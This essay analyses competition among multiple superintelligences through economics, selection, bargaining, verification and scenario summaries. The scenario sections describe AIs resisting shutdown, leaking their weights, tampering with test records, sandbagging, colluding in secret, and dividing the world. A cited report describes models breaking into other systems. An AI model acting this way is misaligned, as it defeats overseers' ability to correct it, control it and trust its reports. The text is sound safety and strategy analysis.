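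Restrepo's figures suggest the shift in income could take years. He puts the world's present computing power at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure, 8 billion brains have about 80,000 times the computing power of all the world's computers. If computing power doubled every year, the upper limit his formula sets on labor's share of income would fall to half after about 16 years and to 1% after about 23. The shift would be faster if AIs did the same work with less computation than a brain, as superintelligences might well do.

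People who own nothing would depend on charity or redistribution. *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's next installment, quotes Bostrom's description of humans who live in poverty on small savings or state subsidies, surrounded by technology they can't afford. The installment calls this unlikely, because people with some investments would do well unless they lost their property or had a great many children. That argument is reasonable while the law protects property, but much less so in a world like Bostrom's 17th-century Europe.

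The shift in income would also change which customers the superintelligences compete for. Today's AI companies want customers who earn wages. As wages become a smaller share of income, the most valuable customers would be other AIs and the owners of chips and power stations.

### Selection among systems

Copying affects which kinds of AI are common as well as how many AIs there are. If systems differ, copies resemble their originals, and some kinds get more hardware than others, the kinds that get more will become more common, whether or not anyone wants this. Biologists call these conditions variation, heredity and differences in fitness.

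Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection and will produce selfish AIs. In his example, companies give their AIs goals and rules for pursuing them. One company tells its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one only tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has all of the first one's options and a few more, so it does better on average. Its owner expands, and others copy the design. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence to people's detriment, so an AI can be selfish without wanting anything for itself. For example, an AI would be selfish in this sense if it helped engineers build smarter successors that people understand less well.

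Hendrycks also tells an optimistic story, in which one trustworthy laboratory sells its AI so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop another. A multipolar takeoff that starts from an open model is much closer to his pessimistic story, because every group that downloads the model can change its rules.

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticizes Hendrycks's argument as purely verbal, although evolutionary biology and economics have many suitable models. The criticism is fair, because the speed of selection depends on numbers that Hendrycks doesn't specify. For example, if a ruthless type starts as 1% of all systems and grows 1% more per generation than the rest, it needs about 460 generations to make up half of the total.

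Hendrycks points out that AIs could pass through many generations in minutes. If owners reassign hardware every night to whichever copies earned most, a generation lasts a day and 460 generations take 15 months. If each generation is a new model that takes three or four months to train, 460 generations take well over a century. With a 20% advantage, the ruthless type needs only 25 generations, or six to eight years of training runs. Selection could therefore be much faster among existing variants of a model than among new designs.

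Generosity might also be a handicap. Take two AIs that each earn 30% a year on their resources. One reinvests everything, and the other gives a tenth of its income to people, so it grows by 27% a year. After 50 years the first is 3.2 times as large as the second. This assumes that the generous AI gets nothing in return. If its gifts win it customers, permits or government protection, it may grow at least as fast as the other.

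Values could change even without selection. AIs that keep learning would pick up opinions from one another, and random changes would mostly lead away from human values, because far more sets of values are bad for people than good for them. This drift is easier to correct than selection. A developer can compare a system with a saved copy and restore the copy if the values have changed. Restoring it puts the developer at a competitive disadvantage only if the new values had made the system more competitive.

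In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI evolution looks more like breeding farm animals than like evolution in the wild. Developers have foresight and choose which traits to copy, so they can select for obedience. Competition between developers doesn't change this by itself, since buyers also prefer obedient products. Boudry and Friederich add that selection is weaker when lineages share their improvements, because a company can survive by copying a rival's good idea without inheriting the rest of its design. This applies especially to open-source projects, which share a great deal.

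The comparison with breeding is a good answer to the claim that AIs will turn on their owners. It works less well against the example of the law-breaking AI, which is perfectly obedient. Its owner profits and other people bear the harm, so the owner has no reason to breed out the law-breaking. Boudry and Friederich also concede that superintelligences would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. In a long competition, owners would be tempted to let AIs decide how many copies to run and how to design the next model, because human supervision is slow.

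Law can remove the advantage of breaking rules if it is enforced well enough. If a violation earns a company $1 million and regulators catch one in five, the fine has to be more than $5 million. Hendrycks recommends institutions that encourage cooperation, along with limits on what AIs may do and careful design of their motives. But the law has to cover every competitor, or the work will move to the country with the weakest enforcement, as it would with rules to protect digital workers.

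### Failures that arise between systems

Well-designed systems can produce a disaster together. Suppose two companies sell the same rare part and let software set the price. The first program always charges 1% less than its rival, to win customers. The second always charges 30% more than its rival, because its company has a better reputation. Each rule is sensible, but together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.30 = 1.287 in every round. A $100 part costs over $1 million after 37 rounds, which could take less than a minute.

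Bostrom's real-world example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour while simple trading programs reacted to one another. A superintelligence would spot a loop as simple as the one between the two pricing programs. But it would also have to deal with other superintelligences, whose plans are as complicated as its own and change when they learn of its plans, so it isn't obvious that greater intelligence on all sides would make such a system easier to predict.

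Copies of one open model could also fail by all making the same choice. For example, a thousand data centers running the same system might all move their heaviest work to the same hour, when electricity is cheapest, and overload the grid. Different systems would have spread the load by accident. Open development probably increases the number of independent operators while making their AIs more alike, so Bostrom thinks its net effect on diversity is unclear.

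The AIs might instead cooperate too well. In the market for digital lawyers, five competing owners make $0.9 million an hour between them. If their AIs acted as one seller, the owners would make $2.5 million an hour, and clients would pay $2.00 an hour instead of $1.11. Human cartels often collapse because members cheat in secret. Bostrom notes that advanced AIs may coordinate by different or more effective means than people can. If they could verify each other's promises, for example by inspecting each other's code, their cartels would be much more stable.

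### What would prolong or shorten the competition

Copying makes it hard for small competitors to survive. When the price of an hour's work is close to its cost, even slightly higher costs can put an owner out of business. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage of an em, or brain emulation, must cover its hardware plus its share of the cost of training for the job, which is split among all the trained copies. If training a digital lawyer costs $10 million and each copy works for 10,000 hours, an owner with 1 million copies pays a tenth of a cent per hour for training, while an owner with 10,000 copies pays 10 cents. At a market price of about $1 per hour, that difference puts the smaller owner out of business.

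Shared technology removes the advantage large owners get from spreading training costs over more copies. If somebody publishes a trained AI lawyer, nobody else has to pay to train one, so an owner of 10,000 copies no longer has a higher training cost per copy than an owner of a million. Open models would therefore prolong the competition most where training is expensive and running the model is cheap. Large owners would still benefit from discounts on chips and access to cheap electricity.

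Human organizations become less efficient as they grow, because their members pursue their own interests and messages take longer to arrive. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, accepts that AIs could largely avoid this. The parts of a single system can all have the same goal and exchange information at network speed. If so, one of the main limits on the growth of companies and empires would not apply to AIs, and the largest AI could keep its advantage at any size.

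Wu nevertheless expects that competition could last, partly because followers need only enough strength to resist the leader, which takes less time to gain than the strength to conquer. Wu also cites AI's energy use. The 2016 version of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, drew about 164,000 watts, while its human opponent used about 20. This argument is weak because the leader's rivals are AIs that need energy too. Energy needs would prolong the competition only if energy became scarcer or more expensive as a system grew.

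The weaker AIs can also join forces. Suppose the leader controls 30% of the world's computing power and its rivals share the rest. It can beat any one of them, but probably not all of them together until it controls about half. If the rivals' resources double every 18 months, as in Hanson's growth model, and the leader's growth rate is 10% higher, the leader needs about 18 years to reach half. In *The Age of Em*, the economy doubles in less than a month. With a doubling time of one month, the same leader would need about a year. Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two, so a competition could span a great deal of technological change in little calendar time.

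Specialization would probably protect superintelligences from competition less than it protects companies today. A superintelligence can learn any job, so rivals could not rely on rare talents, but private data, licenses, factories or a good location could still protect them. Distance matters more to fast minds. Hanson calculates that brain emulations running at 1,000 times human speed need to be within 15 kilometers of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, which suggests many local centers of activity. But one owner could run copies in every center, so separate local markets would not necessarily have separate owners.

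Trade gives each AI a reason to want its rivals intact. An AI that buys electricity from a rival would lose its supplier if it attacked. Hanson argued in 1994 that groups inside one society rarely try to seize everything by force, partly because those who destroy one group can't know who will be next. He thought violence was more common between groups that live apart, and recommended letting digital minds work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. Trade protects a competitor only as long as others need what it sells. If the largest AI could make everything for itself at the same cost, it would lose little by doing without its trading partners.

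Concentrated hardware is probably the biggest threat to a long competition. Every group with a published superintelligence needs chips, so anyone who controlled most of the supply could choose which groups grow. The owner could raise the rent until the others had no money left to expand, or stop selling to them and run its own copies. In the market for digital lawyers, this would move the price from the bottom row of the table to the top, even though everyone still had the model.

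A government could do the same by taking over the data centers in its territory. It would have a strong motive if the AIs there had become essential to its army or its tax revenue. Suppose twelve superintelligences compete, five in one country, four in another and three elsewhere. If the governments of the first two countries each took control of the systems in their territory, the number of independent powers would fall from twelve to five within weeks. The two largest would then be states, which can pay for hardware out of taxes and don't need to win customers.

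## How the competition could end

The competition could end if one superintelligence overpowers the others, if several of them merge, or if all of them accept an agreement that none can break. It could also go on indefinitely if a balance between them holds. Bostrom's 2014 book describes three ways for a singleton to form after a multipolar takeoff: a second technological leap, economies of scale, and a treaty.

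### One system pulls ahead

A competitor that grows a little faster than the rest will eventually dominate them, but a second technological leap could let one competitor dominate much sooner. In Bostrom's example, the first superintelligences are emulated human brains, and some of them later develop a self-improving AI of a different kind. A new weapon could have the same effect.

Open models offer less protection against a second leap than against the first, because a group that uses a published model to invent something better can keep the invention to itself.

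Economies of scale could end the competition more slowly. Bostrom describes "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for a common goal. Such a group would avoid the conflicts of interest that limit human organizations, so it could expand its army without fearing a coup. If growth also brought it cheaper chips and better research, the largest superorganism would gradually absorb its rivals or drive them out. This assumes that the copies stay loyal. Copies that work on different tasks for years might come to disagree, and a large group could then split.

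### Several merge or form a coalition

Two AIs with different goals can merge by building a successor that pursues both sets of goals. If one has 60 units of hardware and the other has 40, the successor might devote 60% of its gains to the first AI's goals and 40% to the second's. Both benefit if the pooled hardware can do something neither AI could do alone, such as resist a larger rival. But each has to be sure of the successor's goals before it hands over its hardware, because it can't take the hardware back.

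Members of a coalition keep their own hardware, so the coalition is easier to form and to break. Suppose any two of three AIs can defeat the third, and 100 units of resources are at stake. If A and B agree to take 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. A can then offer C 50. Whatever split two of them choose, the one left out can offer one of them more. The bidding stops only if two partners do something irreversible, such as merging, or if all three prefer a guaranteed share to the risk of getting nothing.

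### Why a deal is usually better than a war

Suppose one AI has a 60% chance of winning a war against another, and the war would destroy 20 of the 100 units at stake and leave the rest to the winner. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 units to the stronger AI and 0.4 × 80 = 32 to the weaker one. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger AI between 48 and 68 units is better for both. For example, a 60–40 split gives the stronger AI 12 units more than it could expect from war, and the weaker one 8 more.

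If a war would destroy a fraction c of the total, an AI that would win with probability p should accept any share above p(1 − c) rather than fight. The range of splits that both sides would accept is as wide as the fraction the war would destroy. An AI that dislikes risk will accept less, so its opponent can demand more.

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why rational opponents might fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to exaggerate. Suppose two AIs are competing for 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20 and leave the rest to the winner. If each AI thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects 48 units from war, so both would accept an even split even though their estimates conflict.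 If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 56, and no split of 100 units can satisfy both. The AIs could try to resolve the disagreement by demonstrating their strength, but an AI that does this by revealing a flaw in its rival's software also lets the rival fix the flaw.

War can also start because a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. Suppose the stronger AI has a 60% chance of winning today but will have a 90% chance next year. Next year it could expect 72 units from war, so the weaker AI could get at most 28 in a deal. Fighting now is worth 32 to the weaker AI, so it attacks. Both would be better off if the stronger AI handed over 40 units next year, but nothing would force it to keep a promise to do so. With these costs of war, the weaker AI attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

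Fearon also considered goods that the two sides can't divide, such as control of a holy city. He gave this explanation for war less weight, because one side can usually compensate the other with something else. Superintelligences that mainly want chips, energy or space would have little trouble dividing those resources.

Shifts in power are probably the most dangerous of these problems for superintelligences. A state's odds of winning a war against another state usually take years to change by 25 percentage points, but a lead that compounds through self-improvement could change an AI's odds that much in months. A weaker AI might therefore attack a peaceful leader just because the leader is improving quickly.

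### Whether AIs could keep promises better than states

Superintelligences could make promises credible in some ways that states can't. An AI could let a rival study its weights or test a copy of it. It could also change its own goals so that it wanted to keep an agreement, whereas a government can't guarantee that its successors will keep a treaty. Several AIs could also jointly build another AI to enforce the agreement.

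A superintelligence might be able to read a rival's goals from its weights, but the rival might be equally good at disguising them. The inspector also has to know that the rival is running those same weights on all of its hardware. Much of the problem is therefore monitoring computers, as it is for states.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways for the United States and China to check on each other:

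- Spies and satellites could look for secret training runs. This is the easiest method to evade.
- Inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off. This is the most reliable method, but very expensive. A country that hid 5% of its chips could also continue its research at about 5% of the old speed, which would add up over time.
- Tamper-resistant devices attached to the chips could report what the chips are doing. Legal research could then continue, and small secret data centers would have trouble keeping up with it.
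- Officials could answer questions under AI lie detectors, if these ever work well. Politicians would have obvious reasons to object.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes similar checks before anybody builds a superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips to enforce the limits, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The limits on training should be easier to verify than the ban on research, because people can develop new ideas without a large facility.

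AIs would probably keep promises better than states do once they had an enforcer they all trusted. But until the enforcer was ready, each AI could gain by cheating, and they would have to rely on inspections like those above.

A binding agreement might create a singleton that doesn't look like a single power. Bostrom points out that a singleton could contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent enforcer might do little more than guarantee security, and those living under it might hardly notice it from day to day. The AIs under it could keep competing for customers but would be unable to start a war.

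### A balance that lasts

A balance requires each competitor to be able to stop any other from gaining a decisive advantage, but it doesn't require a common enforcer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a version for states called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive attempt to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and because every state knows this, none should try.

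The rivals have to notice the attempt in time. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal allows. A state can see a rival's new data center from space, but it may not see a new algorithm that makes the rival's existing data centers ten times as useful. If it sabotages projects on suspicion alone, it may start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

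Any new technology could also upset a balance of power, so the balance could last indefinitely only if new technologies became less and less dangerous, perhaps because technology approached physical limits and left little to discover. If research went ten times as fast, breakthroughs that now come once a decade would come once a year. A balance that survived centuries' worth of research at today's pace could therefore still collapse within a human lifetime.

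### A worked case: three companies and a leaked model

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) follows a close race month by month until it ends in a deal. The scenario changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027*: the leading American company has two strong competitors instead of none, and its misaligned AI resists being shut down. It also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the US government reacts more competently, and that AIs are better at persuasion. It assumes a fast takeoff and keeps the dates of *AI 2027*, although 2027 was never the team's median forecast.

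In one fictional scenario, OpenBrain leads NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs by one month. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is more than six months behind until Chinese hackers steal an OpenBrain model. All the companies fear losing the race if they slow down. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, has developed long-term goals that conflict with those of its makers. Because it expects them to find out, it lets its weights reach China. There it joins forces with DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned. Neither could seize power alone, so both gain from staying loyal to each other.

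After a whistleblower exposes Agent-4, NeuroMorph merges with Elaris, and NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40% of the combined company. The US government makes Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other's alignment. The results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records, but the President orders Agent-4 shut down. He then forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to Elaris, so the three American competitors become one.

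Agent-4 has copies abroad by then, and it spreads its weights across the internet. It offers help to governments that fear American dominance, and over a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. The United States offers other countries access to Elara-3 and a share in 15% of its AI computing power if they let inspectors search their data centers for Agent-4. The world divides into rival blocs. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response.

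Agent-4 and the Chinese model, now called Deep-2, have gained influence over many countries' weapons, but they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They also expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon, so they offer it a deal. Under its terms, Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth, Deep-2 receives 50% of space, Agent-4 receives 25%, and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

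The three AIs then design an enforcer called Consensus-1, which has to run on most of the world's AI chips. Making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes almost a year. In the meantime, governments switch off about 90% of AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. The White House knows about the division of space, but the other governments think they have signed an arms-control treaty. The deal holds, and decades later people settle their quarter of space under a world government led by the United States.

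### Why the stronger side accepts a quarter

The split looks odd because Elara-3 and the United States would probably win a war. Suppose they have a 90% chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of space's value, leaving 80 of 100 units. Fighting would get them 72 units on average, yet they settle for 25. If defeat is worth nothing to them, settling makes sense only if they value 80 units at most about 11% more than 25.

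A quarter of the universe could plausibly satisfy people who care mostly about surviving and living well, since it is more than they could use for a very long time. It would much less plausibly satisfy an AI that wants as many resources as possible. AI Futures Project similarly explains the split by saying that Elara-3 is averse to risk and to the deaths a war would cause, while its opponents care little about either. An AI that cares about people may therefore get a worse deal than its strength would suggest.

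### What carries the outcome

This ending depends on several steps in the story. The most important for open models is that nobody who downloads Agent-4 can change its goals. It has learned to keep them during further training, and it refuses or deliberately underperforms when people use it against its own interests. A dozen governments running it therefore add only one more power. If each government could retrain its copy, there would be many more parties to the conflict, and three AIs could not settle it among themselves.

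The ending also requires Elara-3 to be aligned. The scenario's lead author admits to being more optimistic about this than the rest of the team. Governments have to keep hidden chips below 5% of the total until the enforcer is ready. The three AIs have to know how to give Consensus-1 the goals they agreed on, and even they are not entirely sure they succeeded. The United States also has to accept a deal while it is narrowly ahead.

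Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found the sequence of events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but said similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have broken out. The lead author also thought the deal could plausibly collapse, but chose to have it hold largely because that was easier to model.

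The lead author concludes that a close race makes companies reluctant to spend computing power on safety, but also puts powerful models on the market sooner, which alerts the public. More companies produce a wider variety of models, which makes both an aligned AI and a misaligned one more likely. The aligned one has the advantages of truth and human support, while the misaligned one can break laws and act without permission. The lead author also concludes that an AI's honesty tends to carry over to its successors, because developers can see when an honest model starts to go wrong.

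The most important lesson for the ending is that cooperation needs credible commitments. In October, Agent-4 and DeepCent's model can cooperate because they need each other. By December, both sides know that Elara-3 may soon be strong enough to defeat the others easily. This is Fearon's problem of shifting power, and they solve it first by shutting down data centers and then by building an enforcer, Consensus-1. The lead author tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but both ran into problems.

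### When one company leads

*AI 2027* ends similarly, though OpenBrain's competitors start three to nine months behind it. In the "slowdown" ending, overseers shut down OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, after finding proof that it is misaligned, and it doesn't escape. The government then closes the AI projects of the five nearest American competitors and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. That leaves two serious projects, one American and one Chinese.

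In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the US and China each have a superintelligence by July 2028. The American Safer-4 is aligned, but the Chinese DeepCent-2 is misaligned and secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of space. Safer-4 gets most of space because its side is stronger. The two AIs present the deal to people as a peace treaty and build Consensus-1 to enforce it. They don't need to replace every chip, because once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, anyone who wanted to break the treaty would have to win a civil war first.

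The number of companies at the start makes little difference. In both stories, the government merges the American projects, misaligned and aligned AIs secretly negotiate, and an enforcer turns the result into a singleton. The aligned AI's share is much smaller in the later scenario, mainly because its opponents have spread around the world and threaten enormous destruction. But the two stories come from the same team, and the later one took Consensus-1 from the first, so their agreement is only weak evidence that real AIs would do the same. *AI 2027* also has a "race" ending, in which OpenBrain doesn't slow down.

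### When power stays spread out

Power could stay spread out if AI stops improving before any system is strong enough to end the competition. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, includes one called "Plateau", in which progress slows before AI reaches general intelligence. In one of its endings, a company releases the weights of a model that rivals the leader's, four months after the leader's breakthrough. Other researchers remove its safeguards, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks. No AI or company takes over, but the United States, the EU and China ban the publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Grok 4 exceeded that limit in 2025.

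The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a plan to keep power spread out even after superintelligence arrives. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies have to publish their research, which lets competitors in other countries catch up. Each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator, and everyone can check what the others are doing. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the team gives this plan or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if that happens.

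Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that such a deal would become more fragile over time. Computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More countries and companies would also have enough hardware to start one. A single cheater could gain a decisive strategic advantage within a week, and fear of this would tempt others to cheat first.

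Under the plan, each country could destroy the other's data centers. The American ones would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the Chinese ones in Canada. American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and vice versa. Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers, but it would expect to lose its own in return, along with most of its factories and robots, so it might prefer to join the race. If a third power such as Europe had data centers near China, the United States would also have to trust China to destroy those when necessary.

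Forethought suggests that countries might eventually let highly reliable AI systems decide whether to destroy a cheater's data centers, and do so without anyone's approval. This would make the threat more credible. It would also create something close to Consensus-1, an enforcer that no single country could overrule, although many companies and countries would still have their own AIs.

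## Whether several superintelligences are safer for people than one

A single superintelligence might have goals that conflict with people's, or it might obey an owner who uses it to rule everyone else. Several superintelligences could reduce both dangers, because each would limit what the others and their owners could do. But with several, there may be nobody who can stop a race, a war or an attack by one of them.

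### The case for several

OpenAI's founders worried mostly that the owner of a superintelligence would misuse it. In a 2015 interview that Bostrom quotes, Elon Musk argued for giving AI to as many people as possible. His argument assumes that AIs do what their owners want, so it gets stronger as alignment improves. Suppose a single superintelligence has an 80% chance of obeying its owner, who has a 70% chance of using it well. The chance of a good outcome is then 56%. Perfect alignment would raise it only to 70%, and all the remaining risk would come from the owner.

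Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still holds a version of this view. At a 2026 summit in India, he said that spreading AI widely is essential for safety and warned that centralizing it risks ruin, according to dig.watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*. He went further in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a podcast interview published on 29 October. A newsletter post about the interview, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one AI with an IQ of a trillion. Altman thinks society is robust because many people work together and keep each other in check. He used to worry that AI would lead to one centralized mind, but now finds teams of AIs that check and compete with one another more promising.

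Altman's comparison varies both the number of AIs and how smart they are. If a trillion AIs were each only slightly smarter than a person, people could probably still understand much of what they did. If ten AIs were each a million times smarter than a person, people couldn't check any of them. His argument therefore supports limiting how far AIs exceed people at least as much as it supports having many. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a month later, endorses both competition, to help prevent a concentration of power, and limits on superintelligence relative to people. Altman also accepts that having many AIs isn't enough. He said that isolating and monitoring powerful models works up to a point, but that people eventually need real confidence that the models are aligned.

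Duettmann's essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that the organization running a single superintelligence would attract ruthless people, because it would have ultimate power, and they would compete to lead it. A good first leader wouldn't solve this problem. If each new leader had a 10% chance of being a tyrant, seven changes of leadership would more likely than not produce at least one.

The organization would also be a single point of failure, since one accident, theft or act of extortion could affect everything. It would probably do less testing than a whole industry, so a deceptive AI would have a better chance of fooling it. Duettmann notes that the public has often found faults in released models that the developers' testers missed. Nuclear-armed rivals might also attack a project that seemed about to take over the world, even before the superintelligence existed.

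Some of these objections are to rule by a small group rather than to a singleton as such. Bostrom points out that someone can oppose a small group capturing the future and still want a world order that solves global coordination problems. It would be harder for one person to corrupt a democratic world government than a company, though the government would still be a single point of failure.

### Testing the argument from numbers

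Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a more general argument and tentatively conclude that several superintelligences are safer than one. Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the survivor is aligned. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can advocate for people.

With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This is a big improvement on 10% if one friendly superintelligence is enough to protect people. If people need more of the ten on their side, the result can be very different:

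| Aligned systems needed, out of ten | Each 10% likely to be aligned | Each 50% likely | Each 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| At least three | 7% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| At least six | 0.01% | 38% | 99.8% |
| All ten | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 35% |

Suppose each superintelligence has an independent 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being aligned. If people need only one aligned system, ten systems are safer than one at all three probabilities. If people need a majority to be aligned, ten are safer only at 90%. If a single misaligned system can do fatal harm, all ten must be aligned, and ten are always less safe than one. How many aligned systems people need depends largely on the offense-defense balance.

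In a larger population, the share of aligned systems tends to be close to each system's chance of being aligned. If 100 systems each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least five are aligned is 98%, but the chance that at least 20 are is only 0.2%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument therefore works if a tenth of the superintelligences are enough to protect people, but not if a fifth are needed.

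If one of ten equally strong superintelligences is aligned, the simplest formula for conflict gives it a 10% chance of winning a war against the other nine fighting together. That is no better for people than a single superintelligence with a 10% chance of being aligned. The advantage of having several comes from bargaining. If the aligned system can negotiate for a tenth of the resources, people are much better off, because most would prefer a certain tenth to a 10% chance of everything.

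Wu goes further than Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein and concludes that in every possible final scenario, competition between several AIs is better for humanity than dominance by one. This conclusion is too strong, as the bottom row of the table shows.

### Shared flaws

The table assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. But ten copies of one model are all aligned or all misaligned, so the chance that at least one is aligned is still 10%. Open development tends to make AIs more alike, which makes their alignment less independent.

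Altman's interview covers a similar problem in ordinary software. AI models had recently found critical flaws that had gone unnoticed for about 20 years in PHP, the code behind much of the web. Websites with different owners shared these flaws because they used the same code.

Separate developers can also end up with similar flaws. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, an October 2026 article by 龙 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, mentions recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into or damaged other companies' systems or those of their own developers, even when they "knew" that they shouldn't. The four companies had built these models separately, but with broadly similar methods. If ten systems each have a 10% chance of being aligned, independently of one another, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%. If there is instead a 50% chance that they are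 independent and a 50% chance that they are either all aligned or all misaligned, that figure falls to 38%.

If a single misaligned superintelligence would be fatal, people are safer when the systems are similar. Ten copies of a model with a 90% chance of being aligned have a 90% chance of all being aligned, while ten independent designs, each with the same 90% chance, have a 35% chance. A carefully tested open model could therefore be safer than many separate projects if nobody changed its goals, but somebody probably would, because anyone with the weights can modify them.

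Bostrom suggests that if having several AIs did help, it might be better for one developer to build them all, since that developer could make them equally strong. But one developer's AIs would probably be more alike, and the developer would have little reason to give them different goals, because an AI with another goal wouldn't work purely in the developer's interest. Different developers would give their AIs different goals without anyone having to plan it. This is the best reason to think openness could help with control, but it holds only if different goals are enough to make AIs check each other even when their designs are alike.

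### Whether people would have a place

People could lose all their power even if no AI dominated the others. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes the main danger as nearly all humans being permanently disempowered, whether by one system or by many. Many misaligned systems of similar strength might compete and bargain with each other while leaving people out completely. Bostrom compares this to what happened to the other human-like species that once shared the planet with *Homo sapiens*, which benefited little from competition among the many modern humans.

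Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, so people might do the same even if most superintelligences were misaligned. A small state can offer territory, soldiers or a vote, and people would also need something to offer. Early in a takeoff, people would own the data centers, control the law and do most physical work, so an AI would have good reasons to want their support. Once AIs had robots and could defend their own hardware, people would have much less to bargain with. People would therefore benefit most from a coalition if they joined early and got lasting guarantees.

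Carlsmith also points out that whether an AI can seize power depends on the opposition it faces as well as its own ability. A misaligned system that appeared among several well-controlled ones would meet much stronger resistance than it would in today's world. This is an advantage of having several superintelligences, but only if the others oppose the misaligned one.

Several superintelligences can keep each other in check only if each is willing to report the others, and they might help each other instead. Suppose a group of misaligned AIs is planning a takeover, and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing the plan. The chance that all of them stay silent is about 60% for ten AIs but only 0.6% for a hundred. This drop depends on the AIs being independent. Copies of one model might all stay silent or all talk, so a hundred copies could be no more likely to reveal the plan than one.

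In the AI Futures Project's story of three competing companies, having several AIs both endangers and protects people. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into a single entity so that neither can easily betray the other, and the ally persuades Chinese experts to doubt the American evidence against Agent-4. But the rival Elara-3 can test Agent-4 in ways no human team could devise, and Elara-3 is aligned partly because its developers used a competitor's research on how to look inside AI models. People would have had neither advantage with only one company and one AI. The story is fiction, so it shows how the two effects could work but not which would be larger.

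Duettmann suggests technical ways to make cooperation safer. Letting AIs read each other's code would help conspirators as much as honest partners. A better safeguard against conspiracy is to give each part of a system only the access it needs for its task. The seL4 microkernel, a small core for operating systems, works this way, and its developers have proved mathematically that it keeps components separate. In a test by DARPA, the US military's research agency, it protected autonomous vehicles and other systems from hackers. Such limits would restrict what an AI could do for its fellow conspirators, but they would be harder to keep in a competitive market, where an AI that runs a whole company needs access to almost everything.

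How AIs would treat people also depends on the AIs' character. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how well AIs that far exceed humans in numbers and mental power would treat people. They differed partly over how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. Cooperation between AIs is less worrying if they stay nice, but if they don't, having more of them may only mean that more of them conspire against people.

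### Losing the ability to coordinate

Bostrom's other main worry is that a world with several powers can't solve problems that require everyone to agree. He imagines that, as biotechnology advances, it becomes cheap to engineer a microbe that devastates nature but very expensive to protect against it. With many independent actors, somebody would eventually release it by accident, in a war, as blackmail or out of a wish to destroy the world. If each actor had a 0.1% chance of doing so in a year, the yearly risk would be about 1% with ten actors and 63% with a thousand. Another technology that superintelligences invent could create the same danger. Open models are a particular concern because publishing them can create thousands of actors.

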